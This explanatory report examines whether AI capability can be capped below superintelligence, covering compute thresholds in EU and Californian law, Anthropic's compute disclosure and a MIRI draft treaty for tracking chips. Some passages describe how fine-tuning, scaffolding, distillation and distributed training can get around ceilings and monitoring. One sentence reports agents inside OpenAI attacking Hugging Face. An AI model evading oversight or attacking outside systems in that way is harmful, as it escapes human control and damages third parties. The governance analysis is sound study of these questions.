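# Capability ceilings for AI: can useful systems be held below superintelligence?

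## What a capability ceiling is and how one can be tested

A capability ceiling is a limit on what an AI system is able to do, as distinct from what people tell it to do or what it tends to do. Most proposals for one aim to keep the benefits of powerful AI while stopping short of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans across most cognitive tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 and signed by about 71,000 people, welcomes AI tools that may bring health and prosperity, but calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations on 30 November 2026 to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and also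 asked for AI "built for science and medicine".

Suppose a regulator wants a rule that permits AI systems that find drug candidates and write software but forbids any that could escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes such a system as operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A rule in those words would be of little use to an inspector, because nobody can tell by looking at a finished model, let alone a planned one, whether it could escape. The regulator needs a proxy that someone can measure, and some reason to think it tracks the danger. Proposals for a ceiling differ mainly in the proxy they choose.

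The regulator also has two jobs. Specification means stating the ceiling so that two competent inspectors would agree whether a system is above it. Enforcement means keeping a system below the ceiling, including after other people have modified it. A proposal can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, a ban on training runs above a given number of arithmetic operations is fairly easy to specify, but a developer might hide a run that exceeds the limit. A company can restrict a worrying model to its own servers even if no one has stated what level of ability makes it worrying.

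### Ability, behaviour and access

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, a paper on how developers might justify the claim that a system is safe, ask why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who cannot walk yet. The robber may be an adult who does not steal. Or the robber may be in jail. (They add a fourth answer, that the head of the security service vouches for the diamond.)

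Only the infant corresponds to a capability ceiling. The law-abiding adult corresponds to a limit on behaviour, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or giving it instructions. The jail corresponds to a limit on access, such as confining the system to a monitored environment or restricting who may use it.

These limits fail in different ways. A limit on behaviour leaves the ability in place, and users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A limit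 on access works only while the access controls hold. A developer relying on one has to promise that nobody will steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and that nobody will modify the system so that it can use its dangerous abilities. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives both promises as examples, and contrasts them with the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The paper puts training a model to refuse under the same heading as that claim, which looks like a mistake for the purposes of a ceiling, since a model that refuses to do something may still be able to do it.

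The most reassuring argument that an AI system is safe is that it is unable to cause serious harm, but this argument stops working as systems become more capable. Clymer and colleagues rate tests for dangerous abilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but weak in scalability, meaning that the argument does not work for systems able to automate half of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, in a large economy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise expects early safety arguments to rest on inability and later ones mostly to rest on something else. Both papers assume that models will keep getting more capable. A capability ceiling is a proposal to stop at a level where the inability argument still works, but it is unsettled how much useful AI is possible below that level.

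### How developers make a model, and when its ability can rise

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of weights (also called parameters) that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

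Even at this stage, the regulator knows the size of the training run better than its result. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the computation spent on pretraining predicts quite well how accurately a model will predict text, but is not a reliable guide to its performance on any single task. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained to generate text, developed many abilities that its trainers had not predicted.

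Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and rewards the model for outputs that score well, such as correct answers to maths problems or code that passes its tests. It can add a lot of capability with relatively little computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the training computation for its R1 model after pretraining, and the reasoning gains were disproportionately large. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier, so a rule written around current training methods could become outdated if those methods change again.

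Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, and anyone who has the weights can do it. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, researchers raised a small model's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 45% to 68% using about 2% of the original training computation. In distillation, the new data are the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. As few as 1,000 such examples have been enough to fine-tune a highly capable model, so distillation can transfer an ability from a system above the ceiling to one that has already passed inspection.

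Developers and users can also leave the weights unchanged and build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps so that it can act as an agent. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed scaffolding, fine-tuning and better prompting, and compared techniques by how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. The paper was a survey, not an experiment, and its numbers are old, but the trend has continued. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from later training and from computation at the time of use.

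That last item is inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer or act. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and on some problems more steps give better answers. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 probably used 10²¹ to 10²² operations on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI reasoning test. An inspector who had allowed the same model only a small amount of computation per question would have measured weaker performance. The computation available for inference is also growing. *AI scaling*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the inputs to AI, put the growth of capacity for agentic inference at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity as a whole (November 2026).

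How a model is released also matters. A company runs a hosted model on its own servers and users reach it through an interface, so the company can watch, update or withdraw it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and apply every technique above, and the developer cannot recall the parameters. Hosted models also change after launch, because developers keep fine-tuning them and connecting them to new data. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that could not help make a biological weapon when tested, but then learns from hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers the missing steps.

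### Counting training compute

Lawmakers have already written thresholds for training compute into statute, and the count itself is simple. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is one step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. For an ordinary large language model the rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) shows where the 6 comes from. Running one token forward through the model costs about 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, costs about twice as much, so 4 more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

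6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* also describes a second method, which estimates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for general-purpose models, gives an example of chips that peak at 989 trillion operations per second and run at half that speed. At that speed, training the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 3.5 million chip-hours, or about fifteen days on 10,000 chips. An outsider could notice that much computing without ever seeing the model.

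The estimates are rough. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) used a fuller count and got results 12% and 13% above the rule of thumb for two of Meta's Llama 2 models. The Commission tolerates an error of 30%. When Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, the hardware and parameter methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Differences of this size matter little for a threshold set at a power of ten, unless a model is close to it.

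The count's omissions are more serious. In some kinds of RL, the model generates its own training data, and nearly all the compute goes into generating it. For AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, generating a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it only about 10¹¹, so an inspector who counted only the training examples would have missed almost all the compute. The formula also leaves out inference compute and scaffolds. If a scaffold is worth a fivefold increase in training compute, the model in the worked example performs on the relevant tests like one trained with about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its official figure is still 6.3 × 10²⁴.

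### Other yardsticks

A regulator could instead measure capability directly, by giving the model tasks and recording how well it does. Success proves that the model has an ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a better prompt or some fine-tuning might have brought the ability out. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. A less direct measure of capability is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Erben and colleagues show that it tends to fall as pretraining compute rises.

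Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could show convincingly that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A red team, whose members play the attacker, lists the ways in which the system or its users could cause an unacceptable outcome. The team then designs harmless proxy tasks that a system would have to master before it could cause one. For an AI that gathers money and power on its own, one proxy is setting up an account on an online marketplace for odd jobs. The developer fine-tunes the model on human demonstrations of the task and shows that it still fails. The developer must also argue that this fine-tuning would have revealed the ability if the model had it, that the model will stay incapable through later learning and modification, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. The argument about fine-tuning is shaky, because there may be too few demonstrations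 or they may show a different method from the one the model could use.

Task scope is a third measure. A narrow system can do only one task or a small family of tasks. Aguirre observes that a chess program may surprise its makers with a move, but it can only play chess. A general-purpose model performs many different tasks, including ones nobody trained it for. The boundary between the two is hard to draw. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, as narrow AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to various tasks, such as predicting protein interactions. Two competent inspectors could therefore disagree about whether a drug-finding system is narrow, even though it is the sort of system the regulator wanted to allow.

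Finally, autonomy is the degree to which a system pursues a goal over many steps without a person deciding each one. Aguirre treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties and fears their combination, so his view allows for capable "tool AI" that stays low on at least one. But autonomy depends heavily on the scaffold, so a user can raise it without changing the weights.

### Four questions for any ceiling

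1. Can anyone check the line before the system exists? Erben and colleagues reckon that a developer has a rough idea of model size and available computation 3 to 12 months before training, and a reliable estimate once it commits the chips, between a few days and two weeks before the start. Ability tests have to wait for a model to test, and a full run typically takes two to six months.

2. Does the line separate what people want from what they fear? A FLOP count is the same whether the model learned chemistry or hacking. Direct tests are closer to the point, but some abilities serve both ends. Skill at writing software also helps to write malware, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, which is welcome or alarming depending on who runs it.

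3. Does the line survive modification? The relevant test is what the system can do after a determined person has fine-tuned it, given it tools and paid for long inference, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a wide range of people could do such work. Clymer and colleagues suggest either monitoring abilities throughout deployment, which requires secure weights, or setting the limit with a margin for later gains.

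4. Who could verify it? For training compute, cloud companies already hold much of the evidence, because they bill by usage. Erben and colleagues see gaps all the same. A developer could split a run across several providers, or own the data centre itself. About three-quarters of data centres lie outside Europe, so a regulator in Brussels would need the cooperation of other governments, above all the United States, to see inside most of them.

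## Training-compute thresholds in law, and the Claude models that fell below them

The European Union, California and New York already use training compute to identify AI models that need closer attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. On the chips in the European Commission's example, a 10²⁶ run takes about 56 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 100,000 chips.

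California's SB 53 counts compute used for pretraining and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A developer therefore cannot get under the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or started to, is a "frontier developer", and one with more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a "large frontier developer". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois.

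None of these thresholds is a ceiling. A company may train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in California or the EU as long as it does the required paperwork and risk management. In California, a large frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each model it releases and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill does not prescribe particular standards for these disclosures, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The thresholds are relevant here because a ceiling on training compute would use the same measure, so they show how well that measure tracks ability.

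### The case for counting compute

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that training compute is currently the best metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. It is a number that correlates with capability and risk, and that developers can measure early and outsiders can verify. California's legislators wanted similar qualities. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to review its definitions every year and to prefer simple tests that developers can apply before training and other parties can check.

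A compute threshold also exempts small developers. Nobody crosses 10²⁶ FLOP by accident, and even some well-known models were trained with far less. In early 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note reproduced on Simon Willison's blog. The law does not cover a startup with less money than that.

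Regulators can also apply a compute threshold without knowing in advance what the danger will be. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, points out that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not yet seen in existing ones. An inspector cannot test for an ability nobody has thought of, but can still ask how large the training run was.

These thresholds depend on the correlation between compute and capability. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether a model's risk profile changes at any particular amount of compute. In December 2026, Anthropic released some evidence on the simpler question of whether the most capable models exceed the thresholds at all.

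### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company uses to train Claude. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that some used considerably less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement the next day in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published at the same time as McCandlish's statement, gave Anthropic's figures for a different measure, pretraining loss.

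*backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), reports that McCandlish said in a follow-up post on X that the number includes RL. Leaving out RL therefore doesn't explain why the number is low. Because the number includes the later stages of training, it is roughly the quantity that SB 53 counts.

McCandlish did not name the models or give a figure for any of them. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from prices and hardware, guessed in the same discussion that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, are below California's threshold. He thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well be above it, and that Opus 5.5 probably is. If he is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, because a developer needs only one model above the threshold to qualify. It would still have to publish a safety framework, but the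 Opus models below the threshold would not be frontier models under the law. The disclosure also doesn't show that any Claude model is below the EU's threshold, which is low enough that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be well over it while still under California's.

Anthropic may be a special case, since McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. But he also said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes that incident, in which agents running inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. If McCandlish is right, the problem extends to at least one other leading developer.

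The episode also casts doubt on the claim that outsiders can verify compute. Nesov had estimated that the original training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and after the disclosure he cut his estimate to well under half that. Part of the difficulty is that chips do arithmetic faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, by a factor of about 2 on older chips and 4.4 on Nvidia's Rubin, according to Nesov. Since SB 53 counts every operation equally, someone who knows only which chips were used and how long they ran could be wrong by that factor. An inspector with the company's training logs would make a much more accurate estimate than Nesov could, but would be relying on the company's own records.

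### Three ways under the line

McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. These include changes to a network's design, to the selection of its training data and to the training procedure, and they let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 are worth about a threefold increase in compute. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the Californian threshold. With the new methods, a developer could train an equally good model with

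3 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3 = 10²⁶ FLOP,

which is exactly at the threshold and so not above it. Both inputs are guesses by an outsider, but the example shows how little improvement it takes to move a leading model from one side of the line to the other.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement is strictly algorithmic. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment that its author wrote mostly with Claude, compares three older families of models on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of two families from 2023 with roughly a tenth of the compute, and the Gopher paper describes no obvious algorithm that would explain the difference. The comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that efficiency also varies between developers, for reasons that may not be public.

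A company can also make a model more capable without crossing the threshold by using more compute at inference. SB 53 counts only the operations that go into making a model, so the compute used to run it doesn't affect its legal status. If a scaffold improved performance on the relevant tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would perform on those tasks like one above California's threshold.

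A model trained by distillation can benefit from compute that may not count toward its own total. A developer could spend 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a large model and then 2 × 10²⁵ training a smaller one on its outputs. SB 53's count covers modifications to "a preceding foundation model", but on a plain reading, a smaller model trained from fresh weights is not a modification of the larger one. Nesov speculates that Anthropic may have done something like this by training Opus 4.8 partly on outputs from the larger Mythos 5. Even if it did, this would not be a serious gap in the law, because Anthropic would still have to account for Mythos 5. The harder case is a rival that collects a hosted model's outputs and trains on them. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) asks for channels through which developers could report such "distillation attacks" to a government agency and to each other.

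### How fast a fixed line erodes

Suppose an ability costs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the compute needed for it falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the cost is

C(t) = 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ

and it reaches 10²⁵ when rᵗ = 10, so that

t = 1 ÷ log₁₀ r.

If r is 3, this takes about 2.1 years. If r is 10, it takes one year.

Estimates of r vary widely. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, which makes r about 1.7. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* sorts models into capability tiers and measures how the training compute needed to reach each tier falls over time. Its weighted average is about a 60-fold fall per year, and its median is 16-fold.

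| Fall in compute needed, per year | Basis | Time for 10²⁶ to become 10²⁵ | Cost after one year of an ability that costs 10²⁶ now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | Reason Foundation, doubling every 16 months | 4.4 years | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 3× | Illustration | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10× | Illustration | 1 year | 10²⁵ |
| 16× | LessWrong post, median | 10 months | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 60× | LessWrong post, average | 7 months | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

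The average of 60 is somewhat doubtful. Excluding some disputed models lowered it to 44, though the median stayed at 16. The analysis also leaves out proprietary models whose compute is unknown. The author gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which would have been the first model in its tier and plausibly used less compute than Grok 3, which is counted as the first instead. If the true starting point was lower, the fall since then was smaller than estimated.

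Another reason to be careful about applying these numbers to a ceiling is that they measure how little compute later developers need to match an ability someone has already reached, and those developers can distil from the leader. If every country enforced a ceiling, there would be no model above it to distil from, so this part of the decline should slow. The part that comes from better algorithms would continue, and McCandlish expects it to speed up as AI systems do more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. I would not put much weight on any single row of the table, but even at the slowest rate, a fixed threshold loses most of its meaning within five years.

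### Lowering the line, or asking less of it

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. It had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. AB 1, a California bill introduced on 7 December, would make the same change and add evaluators working inside the companies (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*).

A single tenfold cut to the threshold gains only the time shown in the table's third column. To keep an ability on the same side of the threshold, the legislature would have to keep cutting. At tenfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ at the end of 2026 would have to fall to 10²⁴ a year later and 10²³ a year after that, the level at which the EU begins to treat a model as general-purpose. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to make its recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the legislature would have to pass a law to adopt them.

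Lowering the threshold also weakens some of the advantages of regulating by compute. A 10²⁵ run takes nearly eight months on 1,000 of the Commission's chips, and a 10²⁴ run takes 23 days. Far more organisations have 1,000 chips than have 100,000, and the smaller clusters are much easier to overlook. Regulators also have more models to supervise. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU's line by the end of 2028. The investor David Sacks objected in October 2026 that a bill with a 10²⁵ line, which he said Anthropic had written, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

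Anthropic's June framework has a partial answer to Sacks. It would cover only developers that pass 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would exempt nearly all startups. The rule is sensible for reporting requirements, since large companies can afford to write reports. But it would leave a gap in a capability ceiling, because a forbidden ability is no less dangerous at a company with $50 million in revenue.

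Many defenders of compute thresholds would say that this expects too much of a threshold. The Centre for the Governance of AI's paper recommends using compute to find the models that deserve further scrutiny, so a model above the threshold might turn out to be harmless on closer inspection. That is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches too many models, but it doesn't help with the Claude models, which fell below it. A later test will clear models that a first filter flags by mistake, but there may be no later test for the models it misses. So a regulator who wants to use compute as a filter has to set the threshold well below the level that causes concern, and accept a longer list of models to examine.

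The remaining option is to pair compute thresholds with tests of what a model can do. Anthropic concedes in its framework that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capability may then make sense. McCandlish likewise wants regulators to look at actual capabilities and at how much AI is speeding up research. But a capability test needs a model to test, so the regulator loses the early warning that a compute threshold gives. To recover some of it, California could use the independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment that its officials recommended in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A developer could declare a planned run because of its size, and evaluators could then test the model at intervals while it trains. This seems the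 most promising use of a compute threshold, as long as the threshold is low enough that the developer has to declare the run.

California may soon debate a second bill of 7 December, SB 27. According to Mowshowitz, it would cap the share of compute that companies spend on AI research and could allow the state to set absolute limits on advances in capability. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements between countries, since most proposals rely on verifying compute. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, and nobody has published that number.

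## A draft treaty that caps training and counts chips

The EU and California let developers train models of any size if they complete the required paperwork. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, would set a limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs, tracks the chips that could perform them and restricts research that would make smaller runs more powerful. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

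The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which no inspector could test for. Anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is therefore legally presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to measure the training run.

### What the draft forbids and what it allows

The treaty's main cap on training compute is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example would need 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about six times the cap. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art when the drafters chose the cap, used about 3 × 10²⁴. They set the cap low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because better algorithms would make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable by the time the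 treaty took effect.

A developer needs permission for any training run that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones. Before starting, it must give the treaty's technical body access to its code and data, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

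Many models above the cap already exist, and anyone can download the weights of some of them. The draft limits further training of these models to 10²³ FLOP. That would have stopped a run like the one that turned a DeepSeek model into the reasoning model R1, which used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP (20% of R1's total of about 4 × 10²⁴), or eight times the limit. It would still allow smaller training runs that improve a model, if the inspectors approved them. For example, fine-tuning like that in the earlier maths experiment, at about 2% of the original training compute, would use about 8 × 10²² FLOP for a model of R1's size.

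Existing models could keep running. The draft's definition of training methods leaves out prompting and other techniques that do not change the weights, so much of what a scaffold adds would stay legal. The draft would, however, restrict research on better inference algorithms. The technical body is expected to keep testing in case new prompting methods make an old model much more capable.

Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling would also remain unrestricted, as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. The technical body could let developers of self-driving cars or medical technology exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. Someone would have to decide which systems are narrow enough to qualify, and experts already disagree about how narrow AlphaFold is.

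### How long a hidden cluster needs

The draft requires registration of any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The time a cluster needs to reach the cap is

t = C ÷ (N × s × u)

where C is the cap in FLOP, N the number of chips, s the peak speed of each and u the share of that speed it achieves. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, sixteen of them need

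10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. A thousand need about a month.

Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and 50% utilisation, so the sixteen chips need only two years. The treaty counts an 8-bit operation in full, so a developer who switches to 8-bit reaches the legal limit sooner, but that would not deter anyone running a hidden project.

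| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (16-bit, 40%) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (8-bit, 50%) | When the authors plan to have such clusters registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, each deadline falls at about the time when one that started training on the first day, at the faster speed, would reach the cap. But the treaty text gives states only 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip threshold, whereas the authors' plan allows two years. Two years is more believable, since the authors think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult.

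### From the factory to the data centre

Chips are the natural thing to inspect because models are opaque. The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes many properties of advanced models as hard to verify, even for their developers, and computing power as one of the most promising things to check instead.

The treaty would have monitors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The supply chain is already concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for them, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. The United States already has export controls on chips, but nobody has yet built a system that tracks every AI chip.

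Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Owners would have to report their clusters, and governments would check the reports against sales records, electricity use, satellite images and interviews with technicians. Large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters would have to move into shared facilities, where their owners could still use them remotely. All of these tools are available now, but the authors estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A thousand of those chips, 1% of the low estimate, could train a model up to the cap in a month.

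Inspectors at a declared site then have to work out what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Nuclear inspectors already use cameras and seals, but methods for checking AI workloads are immature. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The design is still schematic and would not help with undeclared chips. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the draft requires the operator to switch them off, which is technically easy but also stops any useful work they were doing.

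For suspected secret sites, the draft borrows "challenge inspections" from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection needs a consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This looks like a serious weakness in a treaty for two countries that do not trust each other. If an inspection were blocked, they would have to rely on their own satellites and spies, which the draft also provides for.

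### Mechanisms built into chips

Better chips could automate some of the inspectors' work. A chip could show roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. The reply cannot travel faster than light, so its delay limits how far away the chip can be. Another design would make a chip stop working unless an authority kept renewing its licence. The draft also mentions remote switches that would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance.

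As Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, current chips have neither the location nor the licensing mechanism, and owners could not add them later without suitable firmware already in place. Scher and colleagues rely on an outside estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that a competent state could not easily defeat. Barnett, a co-author of the treaty, wrote in *The Closing Window* (August 2026) that chip-monitoring mechanisms still needed to advance beyond prototypes. He wants governments to require location tracking on the next generation of chips. Even if they did, older chips would remain untracked for years.

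### Why the draft restricts research too

The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, and the draft uses a cautious estimate of threefold a year. At that rate, the 16-chip threshold would have to drop to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to give the same protection. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the authors consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Barnett cites estimates of up to sixtyfold a year, which would require the threshold to fall below one chip within months.

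Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold on its own, according to an estimate in the draft. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading models and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow this kind of progress much.

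Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would restrict research into training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper, ways of training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. The treaty's technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea", but argue that capping compute while algorithms improve would only slow the growth in AI capabilities.

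They think the ban is enforceable because few people do this work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and suspect that only a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, notice if they changed jobs and place auditors in some organisations. These measures might expose a large state programme, but a handful of people developing a different approach to AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. Barnett acknowledges that watching human researchers will achieve much less if AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

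### Scattered chips and states outside the treaty

A registration rule based on cluster size also works only if developers don't link small clusters together. Rahman modelled training spread over many small sites and found that a determined, well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold without using a cluster large enough to require registration. The model extrapolates well beyond the largest experiments, so its details are uncertain, but the finding is uncomfortable for MIRI, where Rahman works. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had warned that even modest progress in this kind of training could require very invasive monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

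Rahman recommends a registry of chips, short-notice inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and a limit on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. The current draft includes the memory limit. These measures reinforce each other, because an evader who has to use more sites must also buy more chips and hire more people, any of whom might report the violation. Rahman thinks whistleblower programmes are highly effective against private groups but weak against states, which can keep their staff from reaching a foreign reward.

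States that refuse to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If one started building superintelligence anyway, coalition members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. A state that withdraws would be treated the same way, and would also have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. The threat would be most credible against a weak state. Carrying it out against a nuclear power could start a war that the treaty's supporters also want to avoid.

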